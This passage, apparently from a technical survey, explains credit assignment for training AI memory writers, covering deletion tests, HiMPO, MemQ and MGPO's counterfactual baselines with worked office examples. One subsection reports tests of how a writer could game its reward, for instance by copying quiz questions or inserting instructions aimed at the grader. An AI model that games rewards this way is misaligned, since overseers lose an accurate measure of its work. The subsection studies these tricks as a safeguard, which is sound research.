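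Behnam suggests using the determined values as rewards when training a model to manage memory, with no reward for undetermined entries. No experiment has done this yet. It would avoid rewarding the model for arbitrary values produced by the software, but a new entry remains undetermined until the system has retrieved it alongside different sets of entries. If the model saved a note for a single question many sessions later, it would get no reward for the note before that question and perhaps none afterward, since one retrieval rarely separates an entry's effect from the effects of the others retrieved with it.

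## An entry's presence and the decision to write it

An exact value for an entry can be the wrong reward for the writer, because saving the entry may have changed what the writer saved later. The *presence counterfactual* is what would have happened if a finished entry had been missing when the reader did the task. The *write counterfactual* is what would have happened if the writer had acted differently, including any resulting changes to its later writes. Leave-one-out credit measures only the presence counterfactual.

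### A note that survives in a summary

Suppose that in session 2 the writer saves a note that Priya approves the removal contract. In session 6 it sees its earlier notes about the move and writes a summary: "Removal contract: Priya approves, deadline June 14." In session 9 the manager asks who approves the contract and by when. As before, the reader succeeds with probability 0.8 if it has both facts and 0.2 otherwise.

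Deleting the note just before session 9 changes nothing, because the summary contains both facts. But if the writer had never saved the note, the summary would have contained only the deadline, and the chance of success would have been 0.2. The decision to write the note raised the chance of success by 0.6, but the deletion test assigns it zero credit.

Deleting an entry can also overstate the effect of the decision to write it. Suppose there is no summary, but the manager mentions Priya's role again in session 4, and the writer saves nothing because it already has the note. Deleting the note before session 9 lowers the chance of success to 0.2. But if the writer had skipped the note in session 2, it would have saved the same fact in session 4.

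| What happened to the note | Credit for its presence | Credit for writing it |
|---|---|---|
| The writer copied it into a summary | 0 | 0.6 |
| The writer would have saved the fact later anyway | 0.6 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Copying of this kind is routine. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how memory systems such as Mem0 give the writing model related old entries along with the new messages, so it composes new memories partly from old ones. In one run on LoCoMo, the writer produced 967 entries from 2,795 turns. The store has no record of which details a summary carried over from an older one.

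That paper and *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) are both about erasing personal information. *AfterDeleteBench* deletes a source record but keeps an earlier summary of it, then tests whether a model can still recover the information. The remaining summary is a privacy leak, and it also hides what the record contributed when a developer tries to assign credit. The effect sets that Wolpert and Tumer used with difference rewards would remove the summary too, but only if the developer knew that it came from the record.

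### What a replay costs

The direct way to measure the write counterfactual is to return to session 2, change the writer's decision, and have it process every later session again. In a LoCoMo conversation of 600 turns, with one decision per turn, replaying from every decision would take another 179,700 decisions, plus a new set of answers for each replay. Since the writer's output is partly random, a reliable estimate also needs several replays for each decision.

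Even then, the developer has to choose what the writer does instead, how it behaves afterwards, and how far the replay runs. *VitaBench* (Yu and Hu, 2026) shows how much the length of the replay matters. Yu and Hu generated customer-service histories 120 episodes long. At many points in each history, they tried keeping a memory exactly, shortening it, merging it with related evidence, or deleting it, then ran the same future events for each option. In 56.5 percent of cases, the best option over the next 5 episodes was not the best over the full history. In a simpler set of histories, the figure was 60.2 percent. These replays are feasible because the benchmark specifies in advance what each operation preserves and what resources it uses, which nobody can do for a real writer and reader.

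Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, use a similar counterfactual to define the step that caused a memory system to fail. It is the earliest faulty step whose correction would have rescued the answer, assuming that every later step then worked perfectly. They never run this test, because replaying all the affected steps would take too many resources and a later step might fail anyway. Instead, a model follows a record of which steps used which information. On 160 failures that people had diagnosed, the best version found the faulty step 46 percent of the time, so even a detailed record evidently does not make the responsible write obvious.

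### Hindsight Memory-PRM: deleting the entry the reader cited

A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores individual steps, either alongside the final result or instead of it. In Hindsight Memory-PRM, Jia and colleagues reward a writer mainly for the presence of its entries, then check how closely this matches a replay. For each message, the writer can save a new entry, add a version to an existing one, or do nothing. It can't delete anything, and the store also keeps every turn of the conversation word for word.

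A training episode covers one session. The writer makes eight attempts from the same starting store, and each resulting store is tested with the same quiz, usually of up to 24 questions. The system then works out credit for the entries.

An entry that never appeared in anything the reader or the writer received gets zero credit without a test, because deleting it would leave every prompt unchanged. On LoCoMo, this covers 74.6 percent of entries. When Jia and colleagues deleted all of them as a check, accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The two counterfactuals agree for these entries, because an entry that the writer never received again can't have influenced a later write.

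Other entries need a deletion test, and ordinary questions are badly suited to it. More than half of the conversation turns that contain evidence for LoCoMo questions serve several questions, and near-copies often fill the gap after a deletion. Removing the turn behind a question raised the rate of wrong answers only from 1.3 to 5.2 percent, a difference of $\delta = 0.039$. If the grading has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the number of repetitions needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ is roughly

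$$n \ge \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}$$

The two values of 1.645 correspond to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real effect. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the formula gives about 340 repetitions for one entry and one question. If the difference were close to 1, a single test would be enough.

Jia and colleagues had a model write questions that were each meant to depend on one turn of a conversation. They kept a question only if the reader failed without any of the conversation, succeeded with that turn alone, and failed with everything except that turn. Between 51 and 59 percent of the questions passed. When the researchers tested accepted questions again, removing the turn made the answer wrong 98.7 percent of the time.

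Only a third of the questions that combined several pieces of information passed the selection, so the quiz mostly tests facts one at a time. The office manager's question about both the approver and the deadline, for example, would be rejected because neither turn alone is enough to answer it.

During the quiz, the reader lists the entries it used. The system deletes the cited entry that came from the relevant turn, runs the retriever again, and asks the question again. The result determines the entry's credit:

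| Result | Credit |
|---|---|
| The reader received the entry and answered correctly | 0.3 |
| It also cited the entry | 0.6 |
| It also answered wrongly after the deletion | 1.0 |
| It cited the entry, answered wrongly, and answered correctly after the deletion | −1.0 |

Citations help decide which entries to test. In 154 trial deletions, the reader had cited every entry whose removal caused a wrong answer, but about a third of the entries it cited made no difference. If an entry helps with several questions, it receives the highest positive credit from any of them, not the sum.

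Finally, the system passes credit along the entry's version history. If the writer starts an entry about Priya and later adds the deadline to it, both steps receive the entry's full credit. This handles copying when the copy is a new version of the same entry, because a deletion removes all versions together. If the summary is a separate entry, the reader can still answer without the original note, so the note gets at most 0.6, and only if the reader cites it.

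The writer's reward also includes the quiz score and a penalty for saving nothing from a turn that a failed question depended on. A deletion test has checked the credit for only about 15 percent of the writer's decisions. To cover the rest, Jia and colleagues trained a second model, the *critic*, to use what the writer knew at the time to predict how useful a decision will be. For each decision, training adds up all these rewards from that point to the end of the session and compares the total with the totals from the same point in the other attempts. Each training episode ends with the session, so the reward leaves out any influence a write has on what the writer saves in later sessions.

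### What the deletion tests add

Jia and colleagues trained the same writer with three kinds of credit, using the same reader, and measured the percentage of correct answers:

| Credit used in training | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| With observational credit from retrieval and citations | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| With deletion tests as well | 77.5 | 79.0 |

The gain from 70.2 to 77.5 percent is the better-controlled comparison, because the two versions differ only in whether deletion tests can raise credit to 1.0 or lower it to −1.0. When the researchers gave the top credit to randomly chosen cited entries instead, accuracy was 70.5 percent. Rescaling the observational credit to match the full method gave 70.6 percent. The benefit therefore comes from identifying the right entries rather than from larger rewards. Most of it comes from the positive tests.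 Accuracy was 75.9 percent with only the positive tests and 71.8 percent with only the negative ones.

The earlier gain, from 63.4 to 70.2, is harder to interpret because the observational version used the same specially written questions and the same critic, whose training data included results from deletion tests. A developer with ordinary records of retrieval and citation would probably gain less.

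The LoCoMo results come from 975 questions about only five conversations, though the full method beat the other two on all five. The full method also beat the outcome-only version with a different reader and grader, scoring 74.8 percent to 61.2 percent.

Another version trained the critic on sampled continuations of the episode, which is more like the write counterfactual. It reached 65.0 percent and used six times as many model calls as building the critic's usual training targets. The result suggests that a few noisy replays add little, but it doesn't show that replays are inferior, because this version had no deletion tests during the writer's training.

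### How far presence credit is from a replay

Deleting an entry during training turned a correct answer into a wrong one 68 percent of the time. In the other 32 percent, the answer stayed correct, mostly because the store contained a duplicate or near-duplicate. The 68 percent figure is much less decisive than the 98.7 percent from the test of the questions, which removed the turn from the conversation itself. Because the store also keeps the original turns, the answer can stay correct after a deletion even if the writer saved the fact only once. A wrong answer shows only that the reader did not find the fact, which may still be in the store.

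Jia and colleagues compared presence credit with the effect of the decision to write by replaying 300 decisions, 180 that created entries and 120 that added versions. In each replay, they replaced the decision with doing nothing, let the writer continue, and recorded the change in the final quiz score. The rank correlation between this change and the original presence credit was 0.72 overall, 0.78 for new entries, and 0.61 for added versions.

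The disagreements match the two office cases. The credit was too high for 12 percent of the decisions, because later additions would have made up for the missing write, and too low for 7 percent, because later additions had built on the write. Using the replay results instead would have reversed the direction of training for 8.7 percent of the decisions, most of which were added versions. The researchers estimate that this would have changed the overall training update by less than 5 percent.

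Presence credit is therefore a reasonable approximation in this system. However, the check only compares writing an entry with doing nothing, so it doesn't show whether a differently worded entry would have been better. It also doesn't test the most damaging kind of decision, destroying information, because the writer can't do that here.

Replaying every decision would have been expensive, because a LoCoMo training run contains 1,712 attempts with about 37 decisions each. That is more than 63,000 replays, each with its own quiz. The deletion tests roughly double the cost of the quizzes. The three LoCoMo runs took 1.6 million model calls and cost about 1,100 dollars.

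Giving full credit to every version of an entry also affects what the writer learns. The trained writer's entries had 6.1 versions on average, compared with 1.4 for the model whose examples it first imitated. Dividing the credit by the number of versions reduced the average to 5.4, while accuracy stayed about the same at 77.0 percent. Crediting only the last contributor reduced the average to 3.9 and accuracy to 75.4 percent. Rewarding earlier contributors apparently helps the writer learn to build on its own notes.

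### Trying to earn credit without useful entries

A writer might learn to raise its reward without saving anything useful. Jia and colleagues tried five ways to do this: copying quiz questions into entries, adding instructions to cite an entry, using ready-made answer templates, making entries very long, and inserting instructions aimed at the grader. All five scored 3.1 to 9.4 points below the unmanipulated system.

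The retriever returned copied questions and very long entries more often, but the reader then gave fewer correct answers. An entry can earn credit above zero only if the reader answers correctly. Instructions hidden in entries never reached the grader, which sees only the question, the reference answer, and the reader's answer.

In principle, the critic is easier to fool because it rates a write without information about its consequences. In a test with irrelevant entries full of common keywords, it rated 3.2 percent of them as highly useful. Deleting the tenth of entries that the critic rated highest lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for a random tenth and 0.8 for the lowest-rated tenth. The researchers had rejected an earlier version of the critic that ranked entries well but failed this deletion test. As a further precaution, they reduced the critic's share of the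 total reward from 9.6 percent in the first third of training to 1.8 percent in the last.

These results are reassuring about five obvious tricks, but the researchers chose the tricks themselves, and a writer trained for longer could find others. The presence test also gives the writer an incentive to avoid keeping backup copies, so that each entry stays necessary, and this was not among the five tricks tested.

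### HiMPO: comparing memory before and after a write

In *HiMPO*, the memory is a single summary that a search agent rewrites after every step, so there are no separate entries to delete. The method asks how much each rewrite improved the summary. It measures how probable the model finds the correct answer with the new summary, and subtracts the same measure with the old one:

$$\Delta_t = S(H_t, m_t, z^*) - S(H_t, m_{t-1}, z^*)$$

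Here $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$ are the summaries before and after the rewrite, $z^*$ is the correct answer, and $S$ is the average log-probability of its tokens. $H_t$ is the rest of the agent's context, including the latest search result, and is the same in both terms.

Suppose the old summary contains Priya's name and a rewrite adds the deadline. If the average log-probability of the correct answer rises from −2.0 to −0.5, the rewrite gets a credit of 1.5. It gets no credit for the name, which was already in the old summary. *Learning What to Remember* calls such existing usefulness *inherited utility* and subtracts it in a similar way.

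The comparison also avoids blaming the writer for bad search results. If a search returns a false statement and the summary repeats it accurately, the false statement appears in both terms, so the rewrite's credit should stay near zero even though the final answer is wrong.

The method standardizes $\Delta_t$ across attempts at the same task and then applies a filter. It calculates how likely the model would have been to write this summary if it had known the correct answer, and compares this with the summaries from the other attempts. A summary that scores above the average has high *hindsight relevance*. The filtered credit is

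$$A_t = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,\text{sgn}(\hat{\Delta}_t)\,\log\rho_t\bigr)\,\hat{\Delta}_t$$

where $\hat{\Delta}_t$ is the standardized improvement, $\log\rho_t$ is the hindsight relevance, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. With the usual setting of $\beta$, a helpful rewrite keeps 80 percent of its credit if its relevance is one standard deviation above the average, and 20 percent if it is one below.

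The method then removes any negative memory credit if the attempt succeeded. Next, it passes credit backward, so that each rewrite receives half of its own credit plus half of the total for the next one. If three rewrites have credits of 0, 0 and 0.8, they end up with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. This rewards early preparation, but it also rewards an early rewrite that contributed nothing. The writer receives the adjusted credit in addition to the shared outcome reward.

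On tasks that combine two to ten questions, the method reached an average F1 score of 40.2, compared with 37.6 for MemPO, which rewards a summary for the probability of the answer without subtracting the answer's probability under the old summary. In separate tests on a larger and a smaller model, the researchers removed parts of the method one after another. The larger model's exact matches fell from 49.8 to 48.1 percent without the two adjustments, to 47.3 percent without the filter as well, and to 43.1 percent without any memory-specific credit. The comparison of old and new summaries therefore accounts for most of the gain.

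The researchers also replaced search results with plausible false statements. Summaries that accurately repeated these statements received less than half the memory credit they received under MemPO. When the researchers blanked out one summary in a task attempt, the credit changed most at that step in 68 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent under MemPO.

Rerunning the agent gives weaker support. In 250 attempts at tasks with four questions, the researchers restored the previous summary at a chosen step and let the agent continue. Undoing the rewrite with the highest credit lowered F1 by 0.030. The drop was 0.011 for a random rewrite and 0.003 for the one with the lowest credit, neither distinguishable from zero. The correlation between credit and effect was only 0.16, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.72 for Hindsight Memory-PRM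 because the tasks and measures differ. Even this limited check took many reruns, about 9,500 including those for an earlier screening that blanked out whole summaries.

In the copied-note case, this method would credit the rewrite that first added Priya's name, even if later summaries only copied it. It doesn't measure whether the writer would have added the name later anyway. It can also undervalue preparation, such as starting an empty list of approvers, because the list doesn't yet make the answer more probable and its wording may be very different from the answer's. The backward adjustment restores some of that credit based on how close in time the rewrites are, without checking whether one depended on the other. The method also needs a correct answer to score against, which a deployed assistant usually lacks.

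### MemQ: passing value back through an entry's ancestors

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tracks copying more directly. Its system stores lessons from completed tasks. For each new lesson, it records the earlier lessons it had retrieved for that task as the new lesson's *parents*. These records form a family tree of the stored lessons.

As in MemRL, each lesson has a score that changes with the results of the tasks that use it. When the system retrieves lesson $m$, earns the reward $R$, and creates a new lesson, the difference that drives the update is

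$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m)$$

where $Q$ is a lesson's score. The new lesson starts with the average score of its parents. The term $\gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}})$ therefore gives $m$ credit for the expected value of what it helped to produce. The system also passes $\delta$ back to the parents of $m$, their parents, and so on, multiplying it by $\gamma\lambda$ at each step.

In the office example, the summary's parents would include the note about Priya. Suppose the summary and the new lesson both have scores of 0.5, the reader answers correctly for a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Then $\delta$ is 1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The summary's score changes in proportion to 0.9 and the note's in proportion to 0.36, even though the note was not retrieved for the final question.

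But if the retriever had also returned the parking remark when the writer composed the summary, the remark would be a parent too and would receive the same 0.36. Because the family tree records what the system retrieved, whether or not the system used it, passing credit through the tree can extend the errors of observational credit to entries that played no part in the task. The shrinking weights limit these errors, but they also reduce the credit for an early note that was essential.

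Liao and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks that included programming, data analysis and office automation. It solved 56.2 percent of new tasks on average, compared with 53.7 percent for the best alternative and 53.2 percent for MemRL. They also trained versions without the parts that look beyond the current task. The drops in success on new tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Version | Code generation | Function calls | Data science |
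|---|---|---|---|
| No credit passed to ancestors | 8.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| No credit to ancestors and no value for the new lesson | 5.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

Passing credit back to a lesson's ancestors seems to help. Removing only this part did more harm than removing it together with the part that counts a new lesson's expected value, so counting that value may be harmful unless ancestors also receive credit. Chance could explain some of the difference, since results on the code benchmark varied by almost 3 points between runs.

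Liao and colleagues never remove a lesson and rebuild the ones that came after it, so their experiments don't test what the system would have written without a given parent. They also keep the model that writes the lessons fixed, so the scores affect what it writes next only by changing which lessons the system retrieves.

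## Why subtracting a counterfactual need not shorten the writer's horizon

Most of the credit rules described so far subtract a counterfactual score, which might seem to leave only a reward for immediate improvement. As with difference rewards, though, the subtraction need not change the objective. For a memory writer, the argument has four steps:

1. The reward for a write covers later tasks as well as the current one.
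2. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the write that receives the credit.
3. Subtracting such a term leaves the average direction of training unchanged.
4. Training therefore still rewards the writer for its effect on later tasks, and a well-chosen term makes that reward less noisy.

*Learning What to Remember* makes this argument for a training method called Memory Gain Policy Optimization (MGPO).

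### How MGPO defines credit

In MGPO, the writer goes through a long document in parts, which correspond to sessions. After each part, it rewrites its memory, a single text of at most 256 tokens. A reader with fixed weights then uses the new memory to do a task on that part.

Let $F(t,j)$, the usefulness of memory $t$ for task $j$, be the reader's average score on task $j$ when given the memory as it stood after write $t$. Memory 0 is the memory before the first write. In normal use the reader does task $j$ with memory $j$, so the system's actual score on that task is $F(j,j)$. The other values are counterfactual; for example, $F(1,3)$ is the score the reader would have had on the third task if the memory had stayed as it was after the first write. A developer can measure these values by saving every version of the memory and running the reader with each version on the later tasks.

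The *Memory Gain* of write $t$ compares the memory after the write with the memory before it, on the current task and every later one up to the last task, $N$:

$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} \bigl[F(t,j) - F(t-1,j)\bigr]$$

A write can also help by giving later writes something to build on. MGPO therefore rewards write $t$ with its *reward-to-go*, the sum of its own gain and the gains of all later writes:

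$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{N} MG_k$$

This double sum simplifies. For any one task $j$, the writes from $t$ to $j$ contribute

$$\bigl[F(t,j) - F(t-1,j)\bigr] + \bigl[F(t+1,j) - F(t,j)\bigr] + \dots + \bigl[F(j,j) - F(j-1,j)\bigr]$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to $F(j,j) - F(t-1,j)$. Adding up the tasks gives

$$G_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} F(j,j) \;-\; \sum_{j=t}^{N} F(t-1,j)$$

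The first sum is the ordinary return, the system's actual score on the current task and all later ones. The second is the inherited utility, the score the system would have gotten on the same tasks with the old memory if the writer had never changed it again. MGPO's reward is the ordinary return minus the inherited utility.

### Three notes

Suppose the office assistant's store already contains some notes about the move, and two sessions remain, each ending with a question. With the existing notes, the reader would answer the first question correctly with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.3. In symbols, $F(0,1) = 0.4$ and $F(0,2) = 0.3$, so the inherited utility is 0.7. In the first session, the writer can save one of three notes:

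- X answers the first question but is no use for the second.
- Y helps only slightly with the first question but contains most of the answer to the second.
- Z is an index of who approves what, with the names still missing. It helps with neither question, but the writer can complete it in the second session.

The values of $F$ in this table are invented, and the other columns follow from them:

| Note | $F(1,1)$ | $F(1,2)$ | $F(2,2)$ | Ordinary return | Gain of first write | Gain of second write | Full counterfactual return |
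|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The full counterfactual return ranks the notes in the same order as the ordinary return, with the same gaps of 0.1, because it subtracts 0.7 from all three. The index's own gain is zero, since the old memory would have done just as well on both questions as the memory with an empty index. All of its credit comes from the second write, which completes it, so a rule that left out that later gain would rank Z last.

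Each gain compares finished versions of the memory, so on its own it is a presence counterfactual. But each return also reflects all the writes that came later. Over many attempts the writer sometimes saves X and sometimes Z, so on average training compares these decisions together with their effects on later writes. This comparison is the write counterfactual, and it is made without deliberately replaying any session.

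### Why the subtraction cancels out

In the example, the order of the notes stays the same because the writer starts from the same store each time. Training also combines results from many stores and tasks, which differ in inherited utility. The subtraction is harmless there too, because of how the algorithm adjusts the weights.

Suppose the writer chooses note $a$ with probability $p(a)$. In its basic form, a policy-gradient algorithm, the family to which GRPO belongs, changes the weights by the return multiplied by $\nabla \log p(a)$, the direction that makes note $a$ more likely. If the developer subtracts an amount $b$ that is the same whichever note the writer chooses, the average update changes by

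$$-b \sum_a p(a)\,\nabla \log p(a) \;=\; -b \sum_a \nabla p(a) \;=\; -b\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the weights can raise or lower them all. Researchers call $b$ a *baseline*. It can differ between starting stores, as long as it doesn't depend on the writer's choice. Inherited utility qualifies because the old memory exists before the writer chooses its next note.

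The average stays the same, but individual updates change. Suppose the writer chooses X, Y and Z with equal probability, and one adjustable number controls how much it favors Z. The update to that number would be:

| Note the writer chose | With the ordinary return | With the full counterfactual return |
|---|---|---|
| X | −0.40 | −0.17 |
| Y | −0.43 | −0.20 |
| Z | +0.93 | +0.47 |
| Average | +0.03 | +0.03 |

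The average update favors Z by the same small amount in both columns, but single updates vary much more with the ordinary return (variance 0.41) than after the subtraction (0.09).

Subtracting 1.3, the average return of the three notes, would reduce the variance to less than 0.001, which is better than subtracting inherited utility. GRPO estimates such an average from a group of attempts. If every attempt in the group starts from the same store and faces the same later tasks, inherited utility is the same for all of them, so the group average already removes it and subtracting it as well changes nothing. But MGPO makes only one attempt per document, so it subtracts a running average of past returns at the same position in other documents. Subtracting inherited utility then corrects for differences in how easy the documents are and how good the memories were to begin with.

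That correction is incomplete when facts are useful only together. A store with the approver but not the deadline may be no more useful than an empty one for answering the manager's question, so both have the same inherited utility. Yet saving the deadline completes the answer only if the approver is already stored. MGPO assigns the whole gain to the write that completes the answer. The earlier write still receives credit for that gain through the reward-to-go, but the method doesn't divide the gain between the two writes as Shapley values would.

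### Reward shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved a result about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, and MGPO is a special case of that result. Extra rewards can easily change which behavior is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts how two researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

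Ng and colleagues showed that an extra reward is safe if it has the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action. The *potential* $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in MGPO. An agent that earns a reward for moving to a better state has to pay it back when it returns. Unless the developer knows more about the task, no other kind of added reward comes with this guarantee.

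To see that MGPO fits, let the state be the current memory together with the remaining tasks, and let the potential $\Phi_t$ be the inherited utility. Then

$$MG_t = F(t,t) + \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

which is the ordinary reward for the current task plus a difference in potential. The potential of an unchanged memory still shifts over time, because fewer tasks remain. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove the theorem for potentials that change in this way. They also show that shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of mediocre writers as well as the best one.

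For example, suppose four tasks remain, and the reader succeeds on each with probability 0.8 if it has a certain entry and 0.2 otherwise. A writer that deletes the entry receives a credit of 4 × (−0.6) = −2.4. If it restores the entry at the next step, when three tasks remain, it receives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The net credit is −0.6, which is the loss on the one task that the reader did without the entry. If the developer rewarded improvements but ignored losses, the writer would receive 1.8 for deleting the entry and then restoring it.

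Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a one-sided bonus of this kind on agents navigating a grid. None of the agents learned the task in 20 training runs. Their paper also addresses a possible objection to using inherited utility as the potential, that calculating it requires later tasks the writer can't yet see. They show that the guarantee still holds for an agent that sees only part of the state, because the added rewards telescope along every path.

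### How far ahead the reward reaches

Subtracting inherited utility leaves the horizon of the ordinary return unchanged. In MGPO, the later tasks all come from the same document. The test documents in the main experiment average 6,947 tokens and are split into parts of up to 1,024 tokens, so a typical document involves about seven writes. If the office assistant's training episodes ended after session 9, a list that first became useful in session 20 would get no credit for that use, with or without the subtraction.

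The reward also covers only what the tasks measure. During training, the researchers ran the reader only on the parts of a document that had labeled answers. They gave all those tasks full weight, however late they came. If they had instead used a discount factor of 0.9 per session, a task ten sessions later would have counted about a third as much as a current one. The writer's horizon would then have been shorter because of the discount, not because a counterfactual was subtracted.

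The end of the episode needs some care as well. The telescoping works because the potential is zero once no tasks remain. Suppose a developer ends training at session 9 but adds an estimate of how useful the final memory will be afterward. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the general formula for this situation. Without discounting, it comes to

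$$\text{new return} = \text{ordinary return} + \Phi(\text{final state}) - \Phi(\text{first state})$$

The final state depends on what the writer did, so the extra term changes the objective. This might be desirable for a memory writer, because it rewards preparation for sessions after training ends. But the writer would then be optimizing the developer's estimate, and shaping would no longer be guaranteed to preserve the objective.

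### When later tasks depend on the note

The old memory is fixed before the writer chooses a note, but inherited utility also depends on the later tasks. In MGPO, the document determines those tasks in advance, whereas a real user's next question may depend on what the assistant remembered.

Suppose that saving a note about the contract leads the assistant to remind the manager to have it signed. Her next question is then easy, and the assistant would answer it correctly with probability 0.8 using the old store and 0.9 using the updated one. Without the note there is no reminder, and she asks a harder question, for which the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The ordinary return is higher with the note, at 0.9 against 0.4. Subtracting the old store's probability leaves 0.1 with the note and 0.2 without it, so training would teach the writer not to save the note, penalizing it for making her next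 question easier.

Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, showed when a baseline may use future events. In one of their experiments, a program assigned incoming jobs to two servers. A good decision could look bad because several large jobs arrived soon afterward. They therefore used a baseline that accounted for the actual later arrivals, which the program hadn't known about when it made its decision. This reduced the variance of the updates by a factor of 50 compared with a standard baseline and improved test performance by 33 percent. Their proof that such a baseline is harmless assumes that the program's decisions don't affect the arrivals.

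A memory developer can meet this condition by training on recorded sessions, where the questions stay the same whatever the writer saves, but the writer then gets no credit for notes that improve the course of a conversation. With live users, the developer could use a baseline that depends only on the old memory and the session so far, such as a prediction of the writer's average return.

The condition also explains why MGPO needs the whole reward-to-go. In the example with three notes, the second write's gain subtracts $F(1,2)$, which depends on the first write. This causes no problem as long as the first write's return includes both gains, because the first write's gain adds $F(1,2)$ and the two terms cancel. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes the corresponding problem in reward shaping. If the potential depends on the chosen action, the best action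 under the shaped rewards may not be the best under the original rewards, unless the agent adds the potential back when it chooses.

### How much noise the subtraction removes

MGPO measured how much the subtraction reduced noise in a writer's updates before training it. The test used 261 saved situations from 66 documents, and each situation consisted of an old memory and the next part of the text. The writer continued from each situation up to four times, and MGPO calculated the training update for each continuation with and without the subtraction. The subtraction reduced the variance of the updates by 24.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 6.4 to 42.6 percent).

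With a reduction of that size, about a quarter fewer attempts would give equally precise updates, though the interval ranges from a small benefit to a large one. The researchers calculated the variance for only 12,288 of the writer's roughly 8 billion adjustable weights, so the reduction may differ for the whole model. They also averaged eight runs of the reader to score each memory, while training uses only one. Because the writer was untrained, the result doesn't show whether the benefit lasts as the writer improves.

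Running the reader only once adds noise. To measure it, the researchers calculated gains for unchanged memories using different random seeds. The true gain of an unchanged memory is zero, so any other result was chance. Among real rewrites, 85 percent of the total credit, ignoring signs, came from those whose gain was larger than 95 percent of these chance results. Most of the credit was evidently not due to randomness in the reader's sampling.

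### What the average leaves out

The proof that a baseline is harmless concerns the average update over all the notes the writer might choose. Real training uses a limited number of samples, and each update affects what the writer tries next. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) showed that the choice of baseline can then determine what a model learns. The paper compared two baselines that produced the same variance in a simple problem with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs found the best option. With the lower one, some runs settled permanently on the option worth 0.7.

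A low baseline leaves most returns positive, so training reinforces whatever the model happens to try first. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly concludes that a good baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance. Both papers prove their main results for an algorithm called natural policy gradient, which MGPO doesn't use. Still, they suggest that if subtracting inherited utility improves a writer, lower variance may not be the only reason.

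Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm much closer to MGPO's. They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest open path. In theory, both leave the best behavior essentially unchanged. On a grid with lava, agents learned faster with the path-based potential than without shaping. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on learning speed, but it more than doubled the number of times agents fell into the lava early in training. On another grid, some agents with the path-based potential got stuck in loops and never learned.

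MGPO's training formula also differs from the simple case in the proof. It limits how much each batch can change the writer's behavior and divides the update for each write by the number of tokens in the new memory. Because of that division, a baseline no longer cancels exactly. Suppose the writer is equally likely to produce a 20-token memory or an 80-token one, and the developer subtracts 0.7 from the return in both cases. The subtraction discourages the short memory four times as strongly as the long one, which slightly favors longer memories. The running average should keep this effect small because it brings typical returns close to zero. *Learning What to Remember* acknowledges that the equivalence applies to the underlying objective, not the exact updates.

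Even with perfect updates, the writer may not learn to start an index like Z, which has the highest return only if the writer completes it in the second session. If the writer completes it with probability $q$, and an uncompleted index leaves the chance of answering the second question at 0.3, the average return of Z is $0.7 + 0.7q$. This exceeds the 1.3 of note Y only when $q$ is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. A writer that hasn't yet learned to complete indexes will get a lower average return from Z than from Y, and it may stop starting indexes before it learns to complete them. Subtracting the inherited utility neither causes this problem nor solves it, because it lowers the returns of Y and Z by the same 0.7.

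## Credit rules that do narrow what the writer is rewarded for

The full counterfactual return kept notes X, Y and Z in the same order as the ordinary return because it credited the first write for its effect on both questions and let it share in the gain from the second write. A rule that drops either feature can rank the notes differently, because X answers only the first question, Y mostly helps with the second, and Z is an index that helps with neither until the writer completes it.

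| Credit for the first write | X | Y | Z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counterfactual return | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Z |
| Its immediate gain only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | X |
| Immediate gains of both writes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Z |
| Its gain on both questions, ignoring the second write | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Y |

These credits are calculations from the same invented scores as before, not experimental results.

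The immediate gain, $F(1,1) - F(0,1)$, compares the new memory with the old one on the current question. A writer trained on this alone would learn to save X, which leads to the lowest total score over the two sessions.

The third row is easier to mistake for a harmless rule, because it adds up gains all the way to the last task. *Learning What to Remember* defines it as the "Myopic" alternative to MGPO:

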